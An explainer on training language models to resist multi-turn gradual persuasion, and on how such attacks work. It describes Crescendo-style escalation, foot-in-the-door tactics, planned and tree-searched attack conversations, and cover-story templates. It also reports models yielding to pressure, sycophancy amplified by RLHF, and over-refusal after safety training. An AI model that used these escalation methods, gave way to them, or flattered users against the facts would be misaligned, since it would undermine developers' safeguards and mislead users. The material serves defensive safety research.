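# Training language models to resist gradual persuasion and escalation over many turns

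## What is gradual persuasion, and how is a model trained against it?

Gradual persuasion is an attempt to lead a language model, over several messages, into doing something it would refuse if asked outright. The user may approach the forbidden request in small steps, build a friendly relationship, or get the model to agree to minor points and then appeal to those agreements. Since about 2024, researchers have studied it as a safety problem distinct from the single-message "jailbreak" (an input written to get past a model's safety training), and many have tried to train models to resist it.

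In a harmless invented example, a school gives its pupils a maths tutor built on a language model and instructs it to offer hints but never the answer. A pupil first asks what kind of problem this is, and the tutor explains. In the second message, the pupil says the tutor is far more patient than the teacher and asks for only the first step. In the third, the pupil writes out that step and asks whether it is right, and the tutor confirms it. In the fourth, the pupil asks it to confirm the next line too, since it has just confirmed one. In the fifth, the pupil asks for a worked solution to a similar problem with different numbers, and gets it. In the sixth, the pupil argues that the tutor has already checked several lines and solved a nearly identical problem, so giving the final answer would reveal little more. The tutor gives the answer, though it would have declined if the pupil had asked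 for it at the start.

A *turn* is one user message and the model's reply, so this conversation has six. *Escalation* is the overall move from harmless requests to one the model should refuse, through steps that each look small. The compliment in the second turn is *rapport-building*. The fourth and sixth turns rely on *incremental commitment*, in which the pupil gets the tutor to agree to small things and then uses those agreements to ask for more. The sixth is the *decisive turn*, where the pupil makes the request the tutor should refuse. Researchers call the model playing the tutor the *defender* and whoever plays the pupil the *attacker*, which may be a person or a second language model.

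Zhao, Knežević and Käser (2026), in *Evaluating Answer Leakage Robustness of LLM Tutors against Adversarial Student Attacks*, ran a similar contest with real models. They gave each tutor the solution to a school maths problem, told it not to reveal the answer, and sent it repeated messages using one technique at a time. Made-up reasons why disclosure would help the student worked best. Averaged across tutors, 74% of those conversations ended with the tutor revealing the answer, compared with 47% when the student feigned distress. When tutors did reveal the answer, they did so after an average of 5.1 turns of made-up reasons or 9.7 turns of feigned distress. The tutors were mostly small open models, and the students repeated their pressure more than they escalated it. GPT-5 withheld answers much more reliably, although its hints sometimes gave too much away.

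Incremental commitment comes from psychology, where it is called "foot in the door". *Foot-In-The-Door* (2025), which turns the idea into an automated attack, traces it to a 1966 study by Freedman and Fraser. People who had first displayed a small sign supporting safe driving were much more willing to put up a large, obtrusive one later. In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) tested the technique on GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash with requests for restricted chemistry. Average compliance was 83% after the model had answered an easier request of the same kind, compared with 47% without that step. Praise, the closest the study came to rapport-building, raised compliance only from 19% to 26%. Meincke and colleagues warn against using such figures to rank the techniques, because the wording of each condition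 affected the results considerably.

A harmless exchange beforehand does not have this effect by itself. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, asked nine models for a damning opinion about some class of institutions, either immediately or after the model had answered a neutral factual question on the same topic. Answering the neutral question first lowered compliance on all nine. Haiku 4.5, one of the three models that Meincke and colleagues had tested, fell from 29.8% to 0.3%. The two experiments used different requests, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that what a model has already agreed to matters more than whether it has been chatting. Jordan also tested the opposite technique from human psychology, asking for too much and then retreating to a smaller request. That raised compliance on Anthropic's Opus 5 from 29.3% to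 65.8% and cut it on Gemini 3.1 Pro from 24.7% to 1.7%. Human psychology is therefore useful for finding attacks to try, but it predicts poorly which of them will work on a given model.

### Refusals on one side, views and values on the other

The tutor stopped refusing over the course of a long conversation. Such a conversation can also change the views a model states, or how it ranks two respectable values.

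*Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 assistants by having a simulated user spend five turns with each on each of 38 contested topics. It measured how often the assistant's final position followed whichever side the user took. The median was 50% when the user kept asking for an opinion and 79% when the user argued a case. *Model vs. User* (Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues, 2026) tracked models' values over ten turns, using a simple classifier on their internal activations. Without pressure from the user, the models favoured universalism (care for everyone's welfare) over power, and self-direction over security. A user who pushed for power could reverse the first preference, but one who pushed for security only weakened the second, apparently because it was stronger to begin with.

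Such shifts are harder to measure than a broken refusal, since a model may reject an argument in words and still change its answer. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs* (2026) therefore repeats the original factual question after every persuasive turn, as a separate query outside the conversation. It is even harder to decide what the right outcome would be. With a refusal, the developer decides in advance that, for example, the tutor should not give the answer, whatever the pupil says. But a model that never changed its stated view would be ignoring good arguments along with bad ones, and in the experiments of Liscio and colleagues neither value was wrong to begin with. Most of the training methods described below aim at refusals.

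### How the training works

A chat model bases each reply on its *context*, a growing text that contains the instructions and every message so far, including its own replies. An attacker writes part of this text directly and influences much of the rest. By the sixth turn, the model is continuing a text in which it has already agreed five times. This makes it less likely to refuse, for reasons researchers are still studying. Training changes the model's parameters so that it continues such texts differently.

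*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) trains the model to imitate good replies in example conversations by raising the probability of those replies. *Preference optimisation* uses pairs of replies to the same conversation, one better and one worse, and raises the probability of the better reply relative to the worse. The common version, direct preference optimisation (DPO), measures the change in each reply's probability against a frozen copy of the starting model.

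*Reinforcement learning* needs no model answer at all, only a way to score what the defender produces. The variant that recurs in this field is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced for mathematical reasoning. The defender produces a group of G attempts at the same task, and each attempt i receives a reward R_i. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) writes out the next step for rewards of 0 or 1:

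A_i = (R_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

A_i is the attempt's *advantage*. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely, usually with a penalty for drifting far from the starting model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that every token (a word or piece of a word) in an attempt gets the same advantage. Suppose the defender attempts a conversation 16 times and holds firm in 12. The mean reward is 0.75, and each success gets an advantage of about +0.6 and each failure about −1.7, so each attempt with the rarer outcome has a larger effect on the update. If all 16 attempts end the same way, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that conversation.

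Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ShallowDefend*, trained defenders with SFT, DPO and GRPO on the same data. For SFT, they used safe conversations written by the base model, with refusals where the user attacks and helpful replies where the user is harmless. For DPO, they used pairs of safe and unsafe replies. Their own method uses GRPO with 16 attempts per conversation, chosen so that a group is more likely to contain both outcomes. The defender must write whether it will comply or refuse before it answers, and in the simplest version it earns a reward of 1 if its decision in the last turn is correct.

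Whichever method developers pick, they need conversations in which the defender fails or nearly fails. In *adversarial training*, an attacker finds conversations that make the current defender fail, developers train the defender on them, and the attacker then targets the updated defender. Ma and colleagues run this cycle only once, using *scripted replay*, in which the user's messages are fixed beforehand regardless of how the defender replies. An *adaptive attacker* instead changes its next message in response to the last reply. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) trains the attacker as well as the defender, alternating updates between them. It also mixes harmless requests into the defender's training and rewards helpful answers to them, because a defender rewarded only for resisting could get a perfect score by refusing everything.

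### Keeping score

The *attack success rate* is the share of adversarial conversations in which the defender ends up doing what it should refuse, and the *safe rate* is the share in which it does not. The two add up to 100% when the same judge scores the same conversations. Before Ma and colleagues gave it any safety training, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B had a safe rate of 38.0% on a set of human-written attacks, which is an attack success rate of 62.0%.

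Both numbers depend on the test setup as well as the model. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) point out in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, that jailbreak success varies with what the attacker may do, how many attempts it gets, who judges the result and which defences are switched on. If one paper reports an attack success rate of 20% and another reports 40%, the difference may therefore be no evidence that the first defender is better.

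### Crescendo and the human testers

Two results from 2024 set the current direction of this research. Both concern models that newer ones have long since replaced, so their figures are now only of historical interest.

*Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) describes an attack named Crescendo. The attacker begins with an innocuous question near the forbidden topic and asks for a little more each time, referring back to what the model has just written. The attack is hard to filter because no message needs to contain malicious text. Working by hand, with at most four tries per task, the researchers got nearly every task past the ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama models of the day. They then automated the attack. A later account, *Crescendo* (Russinovich and Salem, 2025), reports that the automated version had an average success rate of 56.2% on GPT-4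 and succeeded at least once on 98% of the 50 tasks.

In a small experiment from the same account, both the early steps and the indirect phrasing of the final one mattered. A three-message sequence led Llama 2 to write a paragraph containing a swear word 99.9% of the time. Without the opening message, the rate dropped to 17.3%. When all three messages were kept but the last one named the word openly instead of referring back to it, the rate was below 1%.

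Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, had experienced human testers attack four published defences, with up to 30 minutes per attempt. The testers exceeded a 70% attack success rate against defences with reported single-digit rates under automated single-message attacks. Of the successful conversations, 91.6% took more than one turn. The researchers advise caution in comparing the human and automated figures because the setups differed. The testers could also use any tactic, including disguised text that has little to do with persuasion, so the 70% figure does not measure gradual persuasion alone. The testers' conversations have since become a standard test set.

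Circuit breakers are a defence that disrupts a model's internal activity when it starts to produce harmful text. They had held unseen single-message attacks to an average success rate of 3.8%, but *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) reports that 54.2% of automated Crescendo runs against them were scored as successes. The attacker had ten turns and could take back and rephrase a refused message ten times. This explains some of the gap, but probably not most of it.

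### What the field disagrees about

Three questions organise the work since then: what data to train on, where to place the reward, and what the training costs harmless users.

Russinovich and colleagues recognized early that a fixed collection of attacks fits only the model that produced it, because each message in a real escalation depends on the reply before it. Developers disagree about how much this matters. *TRACE* (2026), a method built on "contrastive erasure", trains the model on single requests paired with better and worse replies and uses multi-turn attacks only for testing. An unrelated method also called *TRACE*, by Miah and colleagues (2026), trains the model on about 4,900 multi-turn dialogues and teaches it to reason about the course of a conversation.

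It is not obvious which turn the reward should penalize. The tutor broke its instructions in the sixth turn, but one could also blame the fourth, where it accepted that confirming one line obliged it to confirm another. Deciding which turns to blame is called *credit assignment*. A *per-turn objective* scores each reply by itself, and a *whole-conversation objective* scores the outcome. GRPO can use either; *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) describes one version that rewards the outcome and another that rewards each intermediate step. Ma and colleagues reward only the last turn. They argue that the earlier turns are harmless and easy, so rewarding them would mostly teach the defender to resist when resisting is easy.

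The safe rate does not show whether training has made a model less useful to harmless users, since a tutor that refused to confirm anything would score 100%. Refusing harmless requests is called *over-refusal*. When Ma and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with their simplest reward, its average safe rate rose from 59.9% to 90.4%, but its refusals on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that look dangerous, also rose, from 10.0% to 20.4%. XSTest consists of single prompts, so it cannot measure *over-suspicion*, in which a model treats a harmless conversation as manipulation because it is long, warm or gradual. For the first five turns, a friendly pupil who works in small steps and wants only hints will produce much the same transcript as the pupil who is after the answer.

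## Why do models give way after many turns?

Researchers have proposed four main explanations. Safety training may affect little more than the opening of a reply, the model's earlier replies may shape the next one, instructions at the start may lose influence as the conversation grows, and training on human preferences may have taught the model to agree with users. All four could apply in one conversation, but they call for different kinds of training.

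### Refusals a few tokens deep

A language model writes one token at a time, giving every possible next token a probability. Safety training changes these probabilities, and Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, measured where in a reply the change occurs. They took 330 harmful instructions, each with a harmful answer already written, and ran them through models with and without safety training. At each position k in the answer, they compared the two sets of probabilities using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

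D_k = Σ_v p_trained(v) · log [p_trained(v) / p_base(v)]

The sum covers every token v in the vocabulary, and both probabilities are conditional on the instruction and the first k − 1 tokens of the answer. D_k is zero when both models assign the same probability to every token.

Suppose a reply can only open with "Sure" or "Sorry". The base model gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, while the safety-trained model gives them 0.05 and 0.95. The divergence between the two models at that position is about 1.34. Twenty tokens into a compliant answer, the base model might give a compliant next word a probability of 0.90 and the trained model 0.88, a divergence of about 0.002. In the Llama and Gemma models of the time, the divergence was also much higher over the first few tokens than later. Qi and colleagues call this pattern *shallow safety alignment*.

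Two further tests showed how much a model's answer depended on the first words of its reply. Llama-2-7B without safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions, but to only 2.1% when the researchers began its reply with "I apologize, but I cannot". When they began the safety-trained models' replies with the first tokens of a harmful answer, the attack success rate rose from near zero to over 50% as they supplied more tokens.

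Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) offer a reason in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. Once a reply has begun as a refusal, even the base model can predict how it will continue, so training on the later tokens changes the model little. They prove, for both supervised fine-tuning and DPO, that if the base model already gives the next token a probability above 1 − ε, the gradient of its probabilities at that position (which determines how far training can move them) is at most a constant times √(2ε). In their measurements on two Llama models, however, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the opening but settled nearer 0.5 than 1. At 0.5 the bound hardly limits the gradient, so the theorem describes an idealised version of the tendency.

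Ma and colleagues apply this to conversations, arguing that an attacker steers the exchange until a compliant opening is the natural thing to write next. The model then no longer refuses, even though nothing harmful has appeared yet. After confirming several lines, the maths tutor would begin its sixth reply with "Yes, that's right". This is plausible, but Qi and colleagues tested single instructions and wrote the openings themselves, so they did not show that a conversation has the same effect. A model also continues to detect harm once its reply is under way. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that internal signs of harmfulness become clearer further into a harmful reply, especially if the researchers insert the marker that normally opens the assistant's message and read the activations there.

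Safety training can be made to affect more than the first few tokens of a reply. Qi and colleagues trained models on replies that start harmfully and then turn into refusals, which often improved resistance to attacks that target the start of a reply. The staged order of training data in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO between positions 20 and 100. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), which trains models to reason about safety, reports high divergence throughout the reply on safety prompts and very low divergence on general prompts.

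By contrast, Ma and colleagues deliberately concentrate the training effect at the start of the response. Their defender assesses the user's intent before it states its decision, and the divergence that training produces peaks around the decision and then fades. When they removed the stated decision but kept the assessment, the safe rate against human-written attacks fell below that of the original model.

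### The model's own earlier replies

Researchers study how a model's earlier concessions affect it by examining its activations, the numbers it computes at each token. A *probe* is a small classifier trained to detect some property, such as harmfulness, from these activations.

*A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* reports that probes trained on harmful and harmless single-message exchanges classified more than 99% of unseen examples correctly. The researchers then took five successful Crescendo conversations, kept the final harmful reply fixed, and varied how many of the preceding turns the model could see. As they added turns, the probes classified fewer of the reply's tokens as harmful, and the number usually fell sharply with the first added turn.

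It is less clear that the model's own words cause this. When the researchers hid the model's earlier replies, the harmful share rose in some conversations and barely changed in others, where the user's messages probably mattered more. Putting the whole conversation into one user message gave nearly the same readings as the original. The model therefore seems to respond to the content of the earlier text, largely regardless of who wrote it. This evidence comes from five conversations and one type of attack.

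In *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, Husieva and Alvarez (2026) ran three kinds of multi-turn attack on three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and read the activations at the last token of the user's message. They computed a "direction" for harmfulness by subtracting the average activation in harmless conversations from the average in harmful ones. This direction separated the two kinds of conversation better in later turns than in early ones. It had little in common with the direction that separated successful attacks from failed ones, which they used as a stand-in for refusal. On this account, the model's activations represent the harm more clearly as the conversation goes on, but this does not lead it to refuse.

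The two results can both be true. One concerns the model's reply and the other the user's message. The probes in the first study were also trained only on single messages, whereas the directions that worked best in the second came from whole conversations. A harm detector trained on single messages may work poorly on conversations. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) found that information a model represents as factual at the start can be represented as non-factual by the end, which is another reason for caution. Neither study of attacks shows what causes a model to comply. In Husieva and Alvarez's data, the later messages may be easier to separate just because they state the harmful aim more openly.

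If models can recognize harm without refusing, training could link recognition to refusal. *HARC* (2026) proposes this after finding that the directions for recognition and refusal diverge most in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B. It suggests that some jailbreaks work by suppressing refusal while the harm signal remains.

Experiments on ordinary tasks test more directly how a model's earlier replies affect its later ones. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, replayed finished conversations with every earlier reply replaced by "Acknowledged", and had the model write the last reply again. Scores on tasks such as coding and maths rose by an average of only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1, and most of the gain came from a few turns. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) finds that errors and quirks of style in earlier replies can carry over into later ones, although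 replacing the earlier replies with short summaries often preserves quality. Neither experiment measured safety, where the effect could be larger.

Earlier replies can also protect a model. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026), agents that followed a rule in their first answer generally kept following it 80–100% of the time when asked to double-check, though one model, GLM, tended to abandon correct answers. Jordan cites a multilingual study in which attack success fell from 54.7% to 6.6% when the model's first reply was a refusal. That comparison is observational, and models are probably most likely to keep refusing the requests they refuse at once.

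This explanation implies that the defender should train on conversations in which it has already conceded something and must still refuse. A dataset in which the assistant concedes nothing before the last turn would not teach it to do this.

### Instructions that fade

The school's instruction never to give the answer is at the top of the tutor's context. A model draws on earlier text through *attention*, which gives each earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to one. As the conversation grows, more tokens share the same total, so the instruction's share tends to shrink. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) reviews evidence that models follow their standing instructions less closely within a few rounds of dialogue, and that a prompt has less influence on a fixed piece of text as more context accumulates before that text.

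Recent models still drift from an assigned character over many turns. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open models play students with ADHD in 1,200 conversations of 28 messages each, and measured how far the displayed symptoms moved from where they began. Repeating the full character description at intervals cut the rate of drift by 35–38%, and a brief reminder cut it by 22–27%. Specific corrections written by a second model that monitored the conversation cut it by 87%. If the models drifted only because the original instruction lost influence as the conversation grew, repeating it might work about as well as correcting the behaviour. However, each repetition stayed in the context for only one reply, so the comparison is imperfect.

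*DIAL* (2026), a method for adjusting how strongly a model follows an instruction, offers a simple remedy. When its developers trained it on single replies, its effect weakened over a ten-turn conversation, and its score fell to 0.75 at the last turn. They then placed one to four unrelated earlier turns before half the training requests, changing nothing else, and the score stayed between 1.33 and 1.49 throughout the conversation.

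Fading explains the tutor's behavior better than it explains why a model gives out dangerous information. The tutor's rule exists only in the context, while a general refusal to help with weapons is part of the model's parameters and doesn't depend on an early instruction. Many escalations also succeed within ten turns, and Jordan found that one harmless exchange beforehand made models less compliant. Length alone therefore probably doesn't explain most successful attacks.

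### A trained tendency to agree

*Sycophancy* is the tendency to endorse a user's beliefs even when they are wrong. It often increases after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of replies, a *reward model* learns to predict their choices, and the language model is trained to score well on it. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) trace the increase to these human comparisons.

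Their argument begins with the people who do the comparing. Some prefer a reply that supports the user over one that corrects the user, perhaps because it feels kinder or because they share the mistake. The reward model turns such choices into scores r, usually by assuming that

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b)))

Only comparisons between an agreeing reply and a correcting one can make the reward model favour agreement itself. Shapira and colleagues prove that, if the formula fits people's preferences, agreeing replies receive a higher average reward exactly when the logarithm of the odds that people choose the agreeing reply, averaged over these pairs, is positive. A simple majority for agreement is not enough, because a few strong preferences for the correction can outweigh many mild preferences for agreement.

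The next step is optimisation. In the ideal case, training gives each reply y a new probability

π_new(y) ∝ π_old(y) · e^(β·r(y))

where β says how hard the training pushes towards high reward. Suppose a model agrees with some false belief 30% of the time, and every agreeing reply earns one point more than every correcting one. With β = 1, the odds of agreement rise by a factor of e, and the model now agrees 54% of the time. With β = 2, it agrees 76% of the time. A small bias in the comparisons has become a large one in behaviour. If corrections earned more, the same optimisation would reduce sycophancy, and if the model had never agreed in the first place, there would be nothing to amplify. When β is large, the average reward is no longer a safe guide, because a few agreeing replies with exceptionally high rewards can dominate.

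Shapira and colleagues tested how common the bias is by taking factual questions from an existing sycophancy test set and adding pressure from a user who is wrong. For each question, they used public reward models to score 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. Agreement earned the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the questions. They then had a model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. As the theory predicts, increasing the number of candidate replies raised sycophancy on the questions where the reward favoured agreement and lowered it on the others.

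The remedy that follows from the mathematics is to subtract a penalty from the reward for agreeing replies, just large enough to cancel their advantage. This stops training from increasing sycophancy while changing the resulting model as little as possible. In the example, a penalty of one point brings agreement back to 30%. The method requires a reliable way to detect agreement during training, and Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with it.

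It is unclear how much this contributes to gradual persuasion. The definition allows a user's stance to build up over several turns, but the experiments included only one challenge to the model's first answer, and they covered facts rather than refusals. The link is clearest in incremental commitment. When the pupil argues that the final answer would reveal little more, the tutor can either accept a false premise or contradict a friendly user, and RLHF may have made the tutor less likely to contradict the user.

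### Does training on single messages carry over?

If alignment is shallow, ordinary refusal training on single messages should fail once a conversation makes it natural to open a reply with something other than a refusal. Developers could still train on single messages by pairing them with replies that recover from a bad start. The influence of earlier replies is the strongest reason to train on conversations, but one long message works much like a real exchange, which suggests that the content matters more than the format. If fading instructions were the main problem, padding the training examples with unrelated turns might be enough. Sycophancy comes from a fault in the reward, so it is not a reason to prefer either kind of data, and training on conversations with a reward that favours agreement could make it worse.

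*TRACE*, the contrastive-erasure method, states that two models can have the same training loss on single requests even if one never gives an unsafe reply in a conversation and the other gives one at every turn. Small risks also add up over a conversation. If a model that has not yet failed has at least a 5% chance of failing at each turn, it has at least a 40% chance of failing within ten turns.

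The same analysis shows when single-message training can still help:

R ≤ [1 − ρ(1 − e^(2ε − Δ))] · B + L

R is the expected number of unsafe replies in a conversation. B is the risk the original model would have in the situations the trained model encounters, and ρ is the share of that risk in situations with the same harmful intent as some training example. Δ measures how strongly training suppressed unsafe tokens on those examples, ε is how much the risk can differ between the example and the conversation, and L is any new risk elsewhere. With ρ = 0.8, Δ = 3, ε = 0.5 and L = 0, the bound on R is about 31% of B. With ε = 1.5, the bound is no lower than B. If earlier turns make the model represent a harmful reply as harmless, as the probe study suggests, ε would be large.

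Some of the protection from single-message training does carry over to conversations. Across five models and seven multi-turn attacks, TRACE, which trained only on single requests, had an average attack success rate of 29.0%, compared with 52.8% for previous methods. Other single-message training has done worse. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026), which studies models that handle both images and text, reports that two small models aligned on single-turn data scored about 73 for safety on single-turn tests but only 27 and 24 on multi-turn tests. Its own multi-turn training improved safety on both. *TurnWise* (2026) finds a similar gap in general ability between single messages and conversations, which training on synthetic conversations narrowed. Some of what looks like weak resistance to persuasion may therefore be a more general weakness at handling conversations.

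## How are the adversarial conversations made?

Developers usually make these conversations in five steps. They choose something the defender should refuse, plan a series of user messages that leads up to it, and run those messages against a model. A judge, usually another language model, then finds the reply in which the model gave way, and a rewriting model writes a better one.

Suppose a developer wants to train the maths tutor to withhold final answers. A planning model invents a pupil who has missed a lesson and plans six messages, starting with a question about the type of problem and ending with a request for the answer. An attacking model plays the pupil and reads each of the tutor's replies before writing the next message. The judge scores every reply from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (the full answer). Hints might score 1 or 2, the worked solution to a similar problem might score 3, and the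 sixth reply might score 5 because it contains the answer. The rewriting model receives the conversation, the rule and the faulty reply, and writes a new reply in which the tutor says it has been checking the pupil's own work and offers to check the next line too, once the pupil has written it.

The first five turns stay unchanged, so the tutor practises refusing after it has already made concessions. The new reply can be used for supervised fine-tuning, or paired with the old one for preference optimisation.

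### Choosing a target and judging the outcome

Developers usually take harmful requests from published collections of single messages and build a conversation around each one. *LLMs know their vulnerabilities* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2024) started from 600 such requests to make a training set called SafeMTData. *X-Teaming* (Rahman, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) sampled 10,000 requests from 13 categories of risk to make a much larger set, XGuard-Train.

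Some harmful requests don't suit a long conversation. In *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions*, Guo, Xu and Ritter (2026) keep a request only if the model would add something beyond a web search, the result would be usable, and the work falls naturally into at least three stages. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 apply these criteria and rewrite requests that failed, and still discarded a quarter of them. Spreading the remaining requests over several turns raised Llama-3.1-8B's harm score from 10% to 86% and GPT-5-mini's from 0% to 14%.

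The judge determines which conversations enter the training set, and it can be badly wrong. Jiang, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Red Queen*, compared four existing judges with human labels on 100 replies, and none agreed with the humans more than 71% of the time. GPT-4o with a carefully designed prompt missed 72% of the harmful replies, apparently because models often attach a warning to harmful text. Asking the judge about detailed plans in a new prompt raised agreement to 94%. Ma and colleagues object that training on replies a judge has approved passes the judge's errors on to the defender. The final test will not reveal those errors if developers use the same judge for it.

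### Who writes the user's messages?

Conversations written by people take the most work to produce. In the human attacks collected by Li and colleagues, up to three testers worked on each request, up to two reviewers checked the results, and GPT-4o filtered what remained. Successful attacks took between 13 and 17 minutes on average, depending on the defence. The published set contains 537 conversations with 2,912 user messages, about five each, and the testers' notes on their tactics. For safety, the researchers removed all the model's replies and many conversations about biology, chemistry and computer security. Training on the set therefore requires running the messages against a model again, and the new replies may not fit the tester's next message.

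Filling in fixed templates takes much less work. Jiang and colleagues had Llama-3.1-70B write 40 templates, each with three to five turns, in which the user claims to be preventing someone else's wrongdoing. They inserted 1,400 harmful actions into every template, which gave 56,000 conversations. The templates include the assistant's earlier replies, so only the last reply comes from the model under attack. For training, they took 20 successful attacks for each combination of template and harm category, and paired each harmful reply with a safe one from Llama-3.1-405B. DPO on these 11,200 pairs cut the attack success rate from 37.9% to 1.3% on the 70-billion-parameter model, and from 50.2% to 0.1% on the 405-billion-parameter model.

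Those test conversations came from the same collection of templates, so the models may have learned little more than how to recognise one cover story. The story also works without escalation. On GPT-4o it succeeded 64.7% of the time in a single message and 87.6% over three turns, while three-turn conversations without the story succeeded 0.9% of the time. A defender therefore probably learns more from the Red Queen data about disguised intentions than about gradual pressure.

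Ren and colleagues get more variety by building each plan around a person or object connected to the forbidden request. A model lists candidates in six roles, such as those who create something, distribute it or regulate it. It then plans a series of topics that leads from one candidate to the request. For the maths tutor, one path might begin with the examiner who set the problem and another with the textbook it came from. The attacking model writes both sides of the conversation, predicting the defender's replies, which the researchers call "self-talk". They then send the attacker's messages to a real model and can revise any that it refuses.

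For SafeMTData, the attacker was WizardLM-2-8x22B and the target was a chat model from DeepSeek, which also wrote the refusals. The set has 1,680 samples, although an appendix to the paper gives the number of successful dialogues as 1,000. Supervised fine-tuning on the full set, mixed with ordinary conversations, cut the attack success rate on Llama-3-8B from 78% to 32%, while using 500 of the samples cut it to 34%. Adding the remaining samples mostly made the model less capable. Its score on school maths problems fell from 77.9% to 75.5% with 500 samples and to 73.3% with all of them, and its coding score fell from 58.5% to 55.5% and then 52.4%.

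Yan, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *MUSE*, search for a path instead of planning one in advance. Their attacker can add background, break the question into parts or adopt a different perspective, and every choice opens a new branch of a tree. To decide which branch to try next, the search computes

score(c, a) = Q(c, a) / N(c, a) + λ · √(ln N(c) / N(c, a))

Here c is the conversation so far and a is a possible next move. N(c) is the number of times the search has reached c, N(c, a) is the number of times it has made move a from there, and Q(c, a) is the number of those attempts that succeeded. The first term favours moves that have worked, and the second favours moves the search has rarely tried. Suppose λ is 1 and the search has reached a conversation five times. A move with two successes in four attempts scores 0.50 + 0.63 = 1.13. A move that failed on its only attempt scores 0 + 1.27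 = 1.27, so the search tries that move next.

After each turn, the researchers ask the model the original forbidden question, with the preceding conversation as context. If the answer is harmful, they ask the model to reflect and write a safer one, and the two answers form a training pair. (They also make pairs for risky intermediate turns.) The defender is thus trained to refuse an open request after a conversation that has made it more likely to comply. But in many real escalations the last request is indirect, and in Russinovich and Salem's swear-word experiment the indirect wording was essential.

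The most elaborate method is X-Teaming, which uses several models. The planner, GPT-4o, writes two to five plans for each forbidden request, each with a character, a setting, an approach and a sequence of turns. In the tutor's case, the plans might feature an anxious pupil, a parent checking homework and a teacher preparing an answer sheet. A second model, Qwen-2.5-32B, plays the character and writes each message after receiving the last reply, while a judge scores the replies from 1 to 5. If the score falls, another step rewrites the message and resends it. If the plan runs out before the attack succeeds, the planner extends it, normally up to seven turns.

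Rahman and colleagues ran this process against GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3. XGuard-Train contains 30,695 of the resulting conversations, averaging 5.10 turns, almost the same as the 5.08 they count in SafeMTData. X-Teaming's plans for the same request differ more from each other than those from the method behind SafeMTData, with average diversity scores of 0.70 and 0.28.

### What should the defender have replied?

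The simplest correction is a refusal at the decisive turn. Ren and colleagues insert one at the first reply the judge labels harmful. In the tutor's conversation, the refusal's position depends on how the judge interprets the rule. If a worked solution to a nearly identical problem counts as giving the answer, the refusal goes in the fifth turn and there is no sixth.

For XGuard-Train, the rewriting model must explain why the last message is unsafe, decline to give the information, and make the reply fit naturally into the conversation. The explanation can answer the user's argument. For example, when the pupil claims that the final answer would reveal little more, the tutor can reply that checking a line is different from writing one. A standard apology would leave the argument unanswered, so the pupil could repeat it.

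A defender can also intervene before the decisive turn. Guo and colleagues train a separate monitor that reads the conversation and gives the assistant private instructions. It can let a message pass, or tell the assistant to ask about the user's purpose, limit what the reply contains, steer towards a related but harmless goal, or refuse. In the maths tutor example, it might tell the tutor in the fifth turn to have the pupil attempt the similar problem first. The monitor's reward is highest when it intervenes once or twice in a malicious conversation and never in a harmless one.

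Early corrections are hard to write fairly, because whoever writes them knows how the conversation ends. The XGuard-Train rewriting model receives the attacker's goal along with the transcript. In *SafeTy Reasoning Elicitation Alignment for Multi-Turn Dialogues* (Kuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the people who marked every turn of 2,177 adversarial conversations for signs of an attack had also been told the attacker's objective beforehand. The defender has to judge an early turn without that knowledge. Training on corrections made in hindsight could therefore make the defender too suspicious, unless the data also includes harmless conversations that start the same way.

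### Protection against unfamiliar attacks

Rahman and colleagues compared the two training sets by adding each to the same general chat data and testing the trained models against both attacks. The results for Qwen-2.5-7B were:

| Safety data added | Success rate of the attack behind SafeMTData | Success rate of X-Teaming |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.4% | 79.2% |
| SafeMTData | 8.8% | 77.4% |
| XGuard-Train | 18.2% | 40.9% |

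Each training set protects best against the attack that produced it, and SafeMTData gives almost no protection against X-Teaming. Training on SafeMTData also cut the model's score on school maths problems from 70% to 33%, while training on XGuard-Train cut it to 63%.

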